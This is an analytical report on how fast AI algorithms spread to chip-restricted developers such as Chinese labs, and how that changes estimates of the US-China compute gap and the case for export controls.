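# How the spread of AI algorithms to compute-restricted developers affects estimates of the compute gap

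## Why the speed at which algorithms spread matters for chip restrictions

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow Chinese progress in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that Chinese developers have about a tenth as much computing power as American ones. Yet their models trail by months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the US laboratories' lead at six to nine months in November 2026. Kyle Chan put it at several months or more in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026.

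Astral Codex Ten argues that the methods for building models spread quickly. If so, Chinese developers already know most of what the leaders know but lack chips, and a large supply of new chips would bring them close to the frontier. If the leaders instead have methods that take years to spread, Chinese developers would stay behind even with the same chips, because their methods would be worse.

People who argue about chip sales usually make an assumption about how quickly algorithms spread, sometimes without saying so. Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, called chips America's main advantage, arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown it could match the efficiency of US competitors and that Chinese companies can draw on the same public internet data. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also sees compute as the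 American advantage and gives little weight to a few months' lead in research. People who accept those premises have a strong reason to oppose selling the chips, while those who think the leaders' unpublished methods are very valuable have a weaker one and more reason to worry about guarding secrets.

The same question arises whenever a restricted developer, one whose access to advanced chips is limited by law or supply, tries to catch up with a leading developer that can buy whatever chips it wants, but nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and China.

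### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, and reports expert estimates that the number required could reach millions by 2030. Developers also need compute to test ideas before a large training run (experiment compute) and to answer users' requests once a model is on sale. The compute gap is the leading developer's physical compute divided by the restricted developer's.

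An algorithmic innovation is a change of method that gets more capability out of the same compute. Some change the model's architecture, which is the layout of its calculations. In a plain design, the model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A newer design divides many of the parameters into groups and activates only a few groups for each token, so a developer can build a very large model without running all of it each time. Chan describes this design in his testimony, along with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which cuts the work of relating each token to everything before it. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has adopted sparse attention, so the idea passed from one restricted developer to another without going through an American company.

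Other innovations change the training but not the architecture. Developers now widely use a method that doesn't require people to write example solutions. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one measure. It equals A × C, where C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a unit of compute. A developer that learns to reach a given level of capability with half the operations has doubled A, which helps it reach that level as much as doubling its chips would.

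Suppose a leading developer has ten times as much compute as a restricted developer. If their algorithms are equally efficient, the restricted developer would need ten times as many chips to match the leader's effective compute. But if the leader also gets four times as much from each operation, the gap in effective compute is fortyfold, and ten times as many chips would still leave the restricted developer behind by a factor of four.

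Which of these cases is closer to the truth depends on how fast algorithms spread, because the best methods keep improving while the restricted developer learns the old ones. If, for illustration, the best available algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a restricted developer that gets each innovation working six months after the leader is behind by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three), and one that takes two years is behind by a factor of nine. The diffusion lag is the time from a leading developer's first use of an innovation to a restricted developer's working use of it.

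### What fast-spreading algorithms leave unexplained

Fast diffusion cannot by itself explain why the capability lag is only six to nine months. A restricted developer with all of the leader's methods would still have a tenth of the compute, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. That estimate in effect assumes that frontier compute grows by a factor of three to ten each year. Something else must therefore be shortening the lag, and not all of the possible explanations have the same implications for chip sales.

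RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than individual training runs. A country with a tenth of the chips can still assemble enough for one competitive run. The shortage would instead limit how many experiments its researchers can run and how many users its companies can serve. If this is right, comparing the best models understates how much the restrictions hold China back, and new chips might do more for Chinese AI services than for the next flagship model.

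AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* focuses on how concentrated compute is. The US and China both divide their chips among many companies, but a frontier model depends on how much compute one project can gather. The essay credited Google with about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI with 5–10% and DeepSeek with barely 1%. These figures do little to explain the short lag, because they give OpenAI at least five times as much compute as DeepSeek, a gap no smaller than the fivefold national gap the essay assumed. They are more useful as a warning about what China could do if it pooled its chips in a single national effort, as it does in the essay's scenario.

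A third candidate is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Chinese actors have done this through accounts on American models such as GPT and Claude. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic sells Claude and was urging tighter export controls at the time, so its claim needs independent support. Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities without the methods that produced them. If Anthropic is right, a restricted developer could therefore look six months behind on tests while its own methods were considerably further behind, and giving it chips would help less than the tests suggest.

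Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient than the leaders. The algorithmic gap (the leading developer's efficiency divided by the restricted developer's) would then be below 1, and new chips would take Chinese developers further than they took the leader. There is some evidence that they are trying to become more efficient. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted, relative to other work, towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways of using less compute. They do not establish that the controls caused the shift. Much of the research they track also reduces the compute needed to adapt and run finished models, rather than the compute needed to train a frontier model.

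A compute gap that lasts long enough may also produce an algorithmic gap, even if every published idea reaches the other country within a week. Parrack points out that a country with more compute can run more experiments in parallel and, increasingly, more AI systems that do research themselves.

### The restrictions since 2022

The US Commerce Department first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. In between, Nvidia sold the H800, a chip it had made for the Chinese market to stay within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on it, as Jin and colleagues note. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment. The US then eased its policy. On 8 December 2025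 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and from 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightened the controls again by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by using chips remotely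 in third countries.

These rules matter so much because China's top developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, as Blablová and Rahman observe in *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Because policy has shifted back and forth, it is also realistic to plan for a chip infusion, a large one-time increase in the advanced compute available to a restricted developer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese laboratories could use chips of the H200's generation to build training clusters as capable as American ones, which use the newer Blackwell chips, at about 50% extra cost.

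However, some of the compute gap would probably remain even if all restrictions ended. Chan attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent around $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

### How knowledge reaches a restricted developer

Knowledge of how to build models spreads in four main ways. Researchers publish papers, technical reports and code that any competitor can read. Developers release open weights, the trained parameters of a model, which anyone can download to run the model, examine its architecture and train it further. Engineers change employers or talk to friends at other laboratories, passing on unwritten know-how. Hackers and disloyal insiders steal secret weights, code or documents.

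The second route no longer runs mainly from the United States to China. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights later that month. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called it the best open-weight model. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers have made extensive use of American open models. American developers and researchers also use Chinese ones. Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect its architecture, but not its training data or most of its training procedure.

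A restricted developer may also work an innovation out for itself, perhaps knowing only that someone else has managed it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists independent development among the ways to obtain a capability that its owner withholds, along with theft, leakage, distillation, purchase through intermediaries and rival releases. In Commey's model, these routes run in parallel and the quickest one determines the delay. If each has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, independently of the others, their rates add, so two routes that would each take two years on average would together take one year on average. Independence is a strong assumption, since a single event, such as the collapse of a laboratory, could release both its staff and its documents. Still, the model shows why closing one route may add little delay when the others stay open.

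Commey also distinguishes between when someone obtains a model and when they can use it. The same distinction applies to methods. A restricted developer may understand a technique but lack the chips to test it, tune it or run it at the scale where it is useful. In that case, the developer seems unaware of the technique because it lacks compute.

An analyst who wants to know how much of the gap new chips would close therefore has to:

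1. split the shortfall in effective compute into a compute gap and an algorithmic gap;
2. measure the compute gap, which means deciding whose chips to count and for what use;
3. estimate how fast the best algorithms improve, since this converts a delay in months into a factor of efficiency;
4. infer the algorithmic gap from how far the restricted developer's models lag, given the compute behind them;
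5. check that inference against direct evidence on the diffusion lag, first for papers, open weights and reconstruction, then for staff moves, conversation and theft;
6. judge which of the methods a restricted developer has learned it can put to work without more chips;
7. add the new chips and calculate what remains of the gap.

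## Splitting a gap into a compute part and an algorithm part

Because effective compute is the product A × C, the gap in it between two developers splits into two ratios. Write C₁ and A₁ for the leading developer's compute and efficiency, and C₂ and A₂ for the restricted developer's. Then:

total gap = (A₁ × C₁) / (A₂ × C₂) = (C₁ / C₂) × (A₁ / A₂)

C₁ / C₂ is the compute gap and A₁ / A₂ is the algorithmic gap. This split follows from the definitions, so it holds whatever the reason for the difference in efficiency. Leading developers publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders can rarely measure A₁ / A₂ directly, but they can estimate it indirectly from the diffusion lag.

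Suppose the restricted developer has a working version of everything the leader knew τ years ago and has added nothing of its own. Its efficiency today is then the leader's efficiency τ years ago. If the best available efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the leader has improved by a factor of g^τ since then, and so:

algorithmic gap = g^τ

In the simpler of the two models in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966), the technology in use equals the best technology known some years earlier, and the best technology improves exponentially. A follower with a fixed lag then improves as fast as the leader and stays behind by the same ratio. Chinese developers could therefore match the American rate of progress for years without their algorithmic gap changing, and we could not tell from their rate of progress alone whether they were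 three months or two years behind.

Some innovations spread within weeks and others stay secret for years, so the τ in the formula is an average, weighted by how much each innovation contributes to efficiency. If half of each year's progress (measured in logarithms) takes three months to spread and the other half takes two years, the average lag is 13.5 months, and at g = 3 the algorithmic gap is about 3.4. An analyst who timed only published techniques would put the lag at three months and the gap at about 1.3.

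### Compute's share of the total

Subtraction gives no single figure for compute's share of the total gap, because the compute and algorithm parts multiply. Suppose a tenfold compute gap and a threefold algorithmic gap combine into a thirtyfold gap. If the restricted developer gets the chips first, the total falls from 30 to 3. If it gets the algorithms first, the total falls from 30 to 10, and the chips then take it from 10 to 1. Chips account for 27 of the 29 points between 30 and 1 if they come first, but only 9 if they come second.

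Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings and a threefold gap is 1.6, whichever the developer closes first. Compute therefore makes up 3.3 of 4.9 doublings, or about 68%. In general:

compute share = ln(compute gap) / [ln(compute gap) + τ ln g]

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the same accounting to compare models across time. It estimated that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms for pre-training, the main stage of training, had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so the combined gain was about 22 billion times. The paper attributed slightly under two-thirds of that gain to physical compute, while the formula gives 58%.

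The table applies the formula to a tenfold compute gap. It uses growth rates of 3× and 20× a year, the lowest and highest central estimates for pre-training in a review of software progress by the research group Epoch AI.

| Growth in best efficiency per year (g) | Diffusion lag (τ) | Algorithmic gap | Total gap | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 3.0 | 30 | 68% |
| 3 | 6 months | 1.7 | 17 | 81% |
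| 3 | 3 months | 1.3 | 13 | 89% |
| 20 | 12 months | 20 | 200 | 43% |
| 20 | 6 months | 4.5 | 45 | 61% |
| 20 | 3 months | 2.1 | 21 | 75% |

People sometimes describe China's position as almost purely a compute deficit. In the formula, this means the algorithmic gap is close to 1, so a restricted developer with as many chips as the leader would have nearly the same effective compute. This description fits the third row, where the restricted developer would be behind by a factor of only 1.3 with equal chips, but not the fourth, where it would still be behind by a factor of 20.

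The description can be false even when the lag is short, because the algorithm part of the gap depends on how much the leader improves during the lag. If the compute gap is tenfold, compute makes up at least 90% of the total only when the lag is under about 2.8 months for g = 3, or about one month for g = 20. Algorithms account for half of the total once the lag reaches 25 months for g = 3, or nine months for g = 20. An argument that Chinese developers are just six months behind on methods is therefore incomplete without an estimate of g.

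The compute share also depends on the size of the compute gap, so it is a poor measure of diffusion on its own. At g = 3, the share is 81% for both a hundredfold compute gap with a 12-month lag and a tenfold gap with a six-month lag, although algorithms spread half as fast in the first case. The share therefore also depends on whether countries or laboratories are compared. Parrack puts the national compute advantage at about nine to one, but the advantage of one leading US laboratory over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. With a six-month lag and g = 3, the compute share is 80% for the countries and 70% for the laboratories.

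### Innovations of the restricted developer's own

The g^τ formula assumes that the restricted developer only copies algorithms, but Chinese developers also invent their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two of DeepSeek's inventions as examples of excellent research. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Group relative policy optimisation compares several attempts at the same problem with one another, so developers don't need to train a second model to judge them.

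To allow for such work, let u be the factor by which the restricted developer's own innovations, the ones the leader doesn't use, raise its efficiency. The algorithmic gap becomes:

algorithmic gap = g^τ / u

If u is larger than g^τ, the algorithmic gap falls below 1 and the restricted developer is the more efficient of the two. With a six-month lag, this requires innovations worth a factor of more than 1.7 if g = 3, or more than 4.5 if g = 20. If g = 3 and u = 2 with the same lag, the algorithmic gap is 0.87, so a tenfold compute gap produces a total gap of only 8.7. Compute's share of the total gap is then 107%, which exceeds 100% because better algorithms offset part of the compute deficit.

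Only innovations that the leader lacks count toward u. If DeepSeek independently works out something that OpenAI has been using in secret, that shortens DeepSeek's diffusion lag. If DeepSeek publishes an invention and OpenAI adopts it, both companies benefit and the invention no longer counts toward u. Chinese developers have published so much of their work that u may be close to 1 even if they are very inventive.

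*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure such differences using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It takes each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and treats the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(y / (1 − y)), as the sum of effects from training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so any other effect can be converted into a compute multiple by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power. Progress shared by all developers added 0.69 between the first and last periods, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

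By the same conversion, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer and OpenAI is about 10.5 times as efficient, which implies an algorithmic gap of 4.6 between them. But when Mertens and colleagues used only the models of major developers, their coefficients implied a gap of about 1.9. The full sample also puts the Chinese developer 01-AI well ahead of OpenAI, with a gap of about 0.5. All of these ratios are very uncertain. The standard error on OpenAI's effect is nearly as large as the effect itself, and the compute figures for many closed models are guesses by outsiders. A developer's effect in this regression also combines how late it learns others' techniques with what it has invented, and may include gains from training on a stronger model's outputs. The results still show that an algorithmic gap below 1 is a realistic possibility and that a company's nationality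 is a poor guide to its efficiency.

### The symmetry objection

Epoch AI argues that even if algorithms spread quickly, copying them may not let Chinese developers reach the frontier with a tenth of the chips, because a trick narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than the one with more. When both adopt the same trick, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. Knowledge also flows in both directions. Leading developers read the academic literature and can copy open Chinese models. Some researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move from poorly equipped universities to the large laboratories.

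Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had made a similar argument with a formal model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. When efficiency improves, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level for the same spending (the performance effect). If all developers have equal access to the improvement, those that spend the most on compute keep their lead and discover new capabilities first.

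This is compatible with the view that fast diffusion makes chips more valuable to China, although the two seem to conflict. In the earlier example of a fortyfold gap, from ten times the compute and a fourfold advantage in methods, compute's share is 62%. When the restricted developer learns the methods, the total gap falls to tenfold and compute accounts for all of it. The compute gap stays tenfold throughout, but the remaining deficit is now entirely a shortage of chips.

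Copying can also widen the total gap. Suppose the compute gap is tenfold and the restricted developer invents a method worth a factor of four. The total gap is only 2.5 while the developer keeps the method to itself, but returns to 10 once the leader copies it. With fast copying in both directions, the total gap approaches the compute gap, whether it started out larger or smaller. Epoch AI is therefore right that copying cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. This also implies that a developer that has copied everything would gain the most from ending the shortage.

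The objection is weaker when copying helps only the follower. Epoch AI considers distillation the best candidate for this, because a leader gains nothing from imitating a weaker model. It guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. The objection is also weaker for tasks with a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute now hardly improves them. Followers can catch up completely on such a task even if the compute gap doesn't shrink.

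The objection is also about relative position. If both developers adopt a method that cuts the compute needed for any given capability to a quarter, the ratio between them stays the same, but the restricted developer can reach that capability sooner. A government worried about a particular capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, may care more about when the restricted developer reaches it than about who is ahead.

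Equal access is a strong assumption, and Pilz and colleagues drop it later in their paper. They note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that leading companies increasingly keep new methods to themselves, and that others get them only through leaks, staff moves and parallel invention. Under those conditions, the algorithmic gap can stay well above 1, and compute accounts for a smaller share of the total gap.

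### What the formula assumes

The formula gives each developer a single efficiency, but one company's models can differ widely. After controlling for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. On a test of hard mathematics, the factor was 186. Most of the algorithmic gaps in the table above are much smaller than that, so comparing one American model with one Chinese model can easily give the wrong answer. It's safer to compare many models, or the best few from each side.

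Distillation creates a further problem for a single measure of efficiency. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute. If only its own compute is counted, DistilBERT looks more than 30 times as efficient as the larger model. But its developers needed an existing larger model, and the method wouldn't have made a compute budget the size of that model's 30 times as effective. An efficiency estimate based on distilled models is therefore a poor guide to what a restricted developer could do beyond the level of the models it imitates.

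The formula also assumes that an innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale of compute. If some methods improve efficiency only in very large training runs, the algorithmic gap depends on the scale at which it is measured, and the total gap can't be cleanly divided into separate compute and algorithm parts.

Another simplification is to assume that the restricted developer uses what it learns immediately. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months. The diffusion lag includes this time because it runs until the restricted developer has a working version, but an analyst who measures only until a paper appears or an engineer changes jobs will underestimate τ. Adding three months to a three-month lag lowers the compute share from 89% to 81% at g = 3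 and from 75% to 61% at g = 20.

The lag may not be fixed either. Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable to assume that firms would wait equally long to adopt new techniques no matter how profitable those techniques had become. In their second model, a follower improves faster the further behind it is, and the ratio between leader and follower settles at 1 + (ln g) / φ, where φ is the speed of catching up. If φ is 1 per year, which corresponds to an average lag of 12 months, the algorithmic gap is 2.1 at g = 3 and 4.0 at g = 20, compared with 3 and 20 under a fixed 12-month lag. The two models nearly agree when progress is slow or lags are short, but at g = 20 the second model raises compute's share from 43% to 62%. The low shares in the table therefore depend heavily on the assumption that restricted developers don't copy faster as they fall further behind.

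Finally, the formula treats compute and algorithms as separate causes, although a lasting compute gap can also widen the algorithmic gap, as Parrack argued. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage might make research about 1.9 times faster. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which urges tighter export controls, also says that algorithmic improvements both depend on compute and multiply its effect. The evidence from finished models is less clear. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models were, if anything, less efficient than others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the size of a company's models is only a rough guide to how much compute it has for experiments. If Anthropic is right, some of the algorithmic gap results from past chip shortages, and new chips would reduce it only after the restricted developer had spent time experimenting with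 them.

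## Measuring the compute gap

The formula for compute's share needs a single figure for the compute gap, but published figures for the United States and China range from less than 2 to 31. Most of that spread comes from what people choose to measure. They may count the chips in a country or the chips its companies can use, compare whole countries or single developers, and measure how fast the chips calculate or how fast they move data.

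In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which the Institute for Progress published in December, Pilz and Khan (2026) projected how much compute the largest developers would have at the end of 2026. The five largest US developers would have an average of 1.37 million Nvidia B300 equivalents each, and the five largest Chinese developers would have an average of 130,000. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

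The study's title shows its policy aim. The Institute for Progress has also warned that the American advantage would shrink dramatically if the US sold China the B30A, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It isn't clear which way this position would bias the estimate, since supporters of export controls could cite a large gap as evidence that the controls work or a small one as evidence that they need tightening.

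The table matches each way of measuring the gap with a question it suits.

| What the ratio compares | US to China | Source | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | 11 | Pilz and Khan | What could each government inspect or requisition? |
| Chips that each country's companies use, wherever they are | 8.1 | Pilz and Khan | What can each country's AI industry do now? |
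| Memory bandwidth | 6.2 | Pilz and Khan | How many users or AI agents can each country serve? |
| Average of the top five developers | 10 | Pilz and Khan | How do typical leading companies compare? |
| A leading US laboratory and a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 | Parrack | How far apart could two particular companies' models be? |
| The leading US project and a pooled Chinese one | 1.5–2 | AI Futures Project | What could China build in a single national effort? |
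| Chips acquired during 2026, with no US exports or smuggling | 31 | Institute for Progress | Is the gap growing or shrinking? |

### Chips in a country and chips its companies can use

Counting chips by location underestimates the compute available to Chinese developers, because they rent many chips abroad, especially in South-East Asia. When Pilz and Khan assign chips to the user's home country, their American-to-Chinese ratio falls from 11 to 8.1. If the American total barely changes, chips abroad add about a third to what Chinese companies have at home. The two ratios may move closer together if the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres (discussed in Lim 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*) cuts off much of this supply.

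The compute gap can also be measured by ownership, but estimates differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American technology companies owned more than 70%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the roughly 20 million that leading chip designers had sold. Both sources measure compute in H100-equivalents. An analyst calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains.

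The two estimates are similar when they cover the same chips. In ChinaTalk's figures, legal purchases of foreign chips (460,000 H100-equivalents) and Huawei's chips (700,000) make up about 6% of the world total, close to the share Epoch AI estimates. ChinaTalk then adds about 200,000 from smaller Chinese chipmakers, 450,000 smuggled and just over a million rented abroad. ChinaTalk's wider count is the better starting point for estimating what new chips would add, because a developer can train a model on a rented or smuggled chip as well as on one it bought legally.

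The wider count is also much less certain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If the world total is 20 million, the rest of the world has between three and ten times China's compute. Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot involving executives at the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. But replacing ChinaTalk's central smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's would raise China's total by only about 7%.

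Rented chips could matter more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were commercially available to rent. This is the most that Chinese companies could be renting, and it is nine times ChinaTalk's central estimate. Cloud companies don't publish how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated demand by adding up the compute that China's AI services and training runs would need. It reached nearly the same total, and the two authors compared their work only after finishing. The agreement is reassuring but may be partly luck, because the largest item in the second article's estimate of compute for running models depends on a guess that Chinese businesses use AI models through APIs about 40% as much as American ones do.

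### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip can calculate. A chip must also move data between its memory and calculating units, and its memory bandwidth is the maximum rate at which it can do so. In training, a chip reads a set of parameters once and applies it to many tokens, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. When a model answers a user, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must read the active parameters again for each one, so bandwidth often limits the speed.

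Nvidia designed the H20 for China with only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed. Yet a single H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving users, according to ChinaTalk. The H20 makes China look weaker on arithmetic than on bandwidth, which is consistent with Pilz and Khan's ratio falling to 6.2 when they measure bandwidth.

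The choice of measure also affects estimated growth rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Arithmetic is still the better measure for a large pre-training run. Bandwidth suits questions about AI services and also matters for training in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones.

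Neither measure accounts for how well the chips work in practice. The Huawei Ascend 910C's specified arithmetic speed is about 76% of the H100's, but Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which it reached about 60%. They also found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips to serve users and keep their Nvidia chips for training. An estimate of China's training compute should therefore give Huawei's chips less weight than their specifications suggest.

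ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* recounts Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's argument that China can make up for weaker chips by combining four or ten times as many. Using more chips works better for serving users than for training, because a few chips can answer a request, while thousands of chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. Blablová and Rahman note that Huawei's network for exchanging these results has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

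The delay in sending data over long distances is a weak reason to leave rented chips abroad out of estimates of Chinese developers' training compute. ChinaTalk doubts, because of this delay, that the developers can use such chips for large training runs. But nearly all training traffic runs between chips inside the data centre, so the distance to the engineers matters little. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad, which a reader raised in reply to ChinaTalk's article, may be a bigger obstacle.

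### One country's total and one developer's share

A country's total compute is useful for estimating how much AI it can run across its economy or armed forces, but less useful for estimating the best model that one of its developers can build. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That is consistent with ChinaTalk's figure of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China and Epoch AI's figure of 1.74 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025. If the Chinese total also includes rented chips, OpenAI has only about 60% as much.

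Pilz and Khan's ratio is higher for the top five developers (10) than for all companies in each country (8.1). This suggests that the Chinese top five hold a smaller share of their country's compute than the American top five do. Blablová and Rahman likewise describe Chinese chips as scattered among dozens of developers. Compute also varies within the top five. In Pilz and Khan's projections, ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, has far more compute than DeepSeek. To explain DeepSeek's results, an analyst therefore needs an estimate of DeepSeek's own compute rather than the top-five average.

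Few companies disclose how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate the number from other figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains two methods, one of which starts from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power each type of Nvidia chip draws and the mix of types Nvidia had been selling.

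The other method estimates compute from spending. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on cloud computing, at about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Running one H100-equivalent all year (8,760 hours) would then cost about $17,000, so $3.58 billion would pay for about 209,000 of them.

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the two methods give similar estimates, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents from power and 1.64 million from spending. The results differ more for Anthropic. Its cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of the year at about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. A spending ratio can therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two, even between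 two well-studied American companies.

Spending comparisons with China need a further correction for price. The AI Futures Project cited reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimated that export controls made their compute 60% more expensive. If both figures are right, Chinese companies bought less than a sixth as much compute as American ones that year.

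The American half of Pilz and Khan's ratio can also be checked against Epoch AI's data. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives central estimates for the five largest US developers that average 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, as Epoch AI assumes for a similar Nvidia chip, Pilz and Khan's projection for the end of 2026 is about 3.5 million. That requires 2.8-fold growth in 2026, which is plausible given that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 and it committed to tripling its spending in 2026. Epoch AI has not published matching estimates for Chinese developers, so their Chinese figure of 130,000 is harder to check.

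### Concentrating a country's compute

A government can change the compute ratio between leading projects without adding chips by moving its country's compute into one project. The AI Futures Project estimated that the US had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a fivefold national gap. In its scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, into a national project. American chips stay divided among competing companies, and the leading company has 15–20% of the world total. The leading American project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times the Chinese project's share.

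Pilz and Khan's figures give a similar result. If the five largest Chinese developers pooled all their compute, they would have 650,000 B300-equivalents, about half as much as the average top-five US developer. Pilz and Khan also project that Chinese compute would still be divided among several developers at the end of 2026. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China begins to concentrate its compute that year.

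Pooling would be less effective than this arithmetic implies. The chips are in many data centres, and Huawei's run on different software from Nvidia's, so a single project couldn't easily use them all for one training run. Scattered chips would be easier to use for experiments, which are smaller. The companies would also have fewer chips left to serve their customers, and some are already short. Lim notes reports from November that DeepSeek had cut off long conversations and capped daily use for free users.

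### All compute, experiments or the largest training run

The gap can also differ between compute used for research and training and compute used to serve users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for each. A restricted developer with fewer customers might use a larger share for research and training. If the leader has ten times as much compute but uses half of it for research and training, while the follower uses 80%, the gap in research and training compute is 6.3 to 1.

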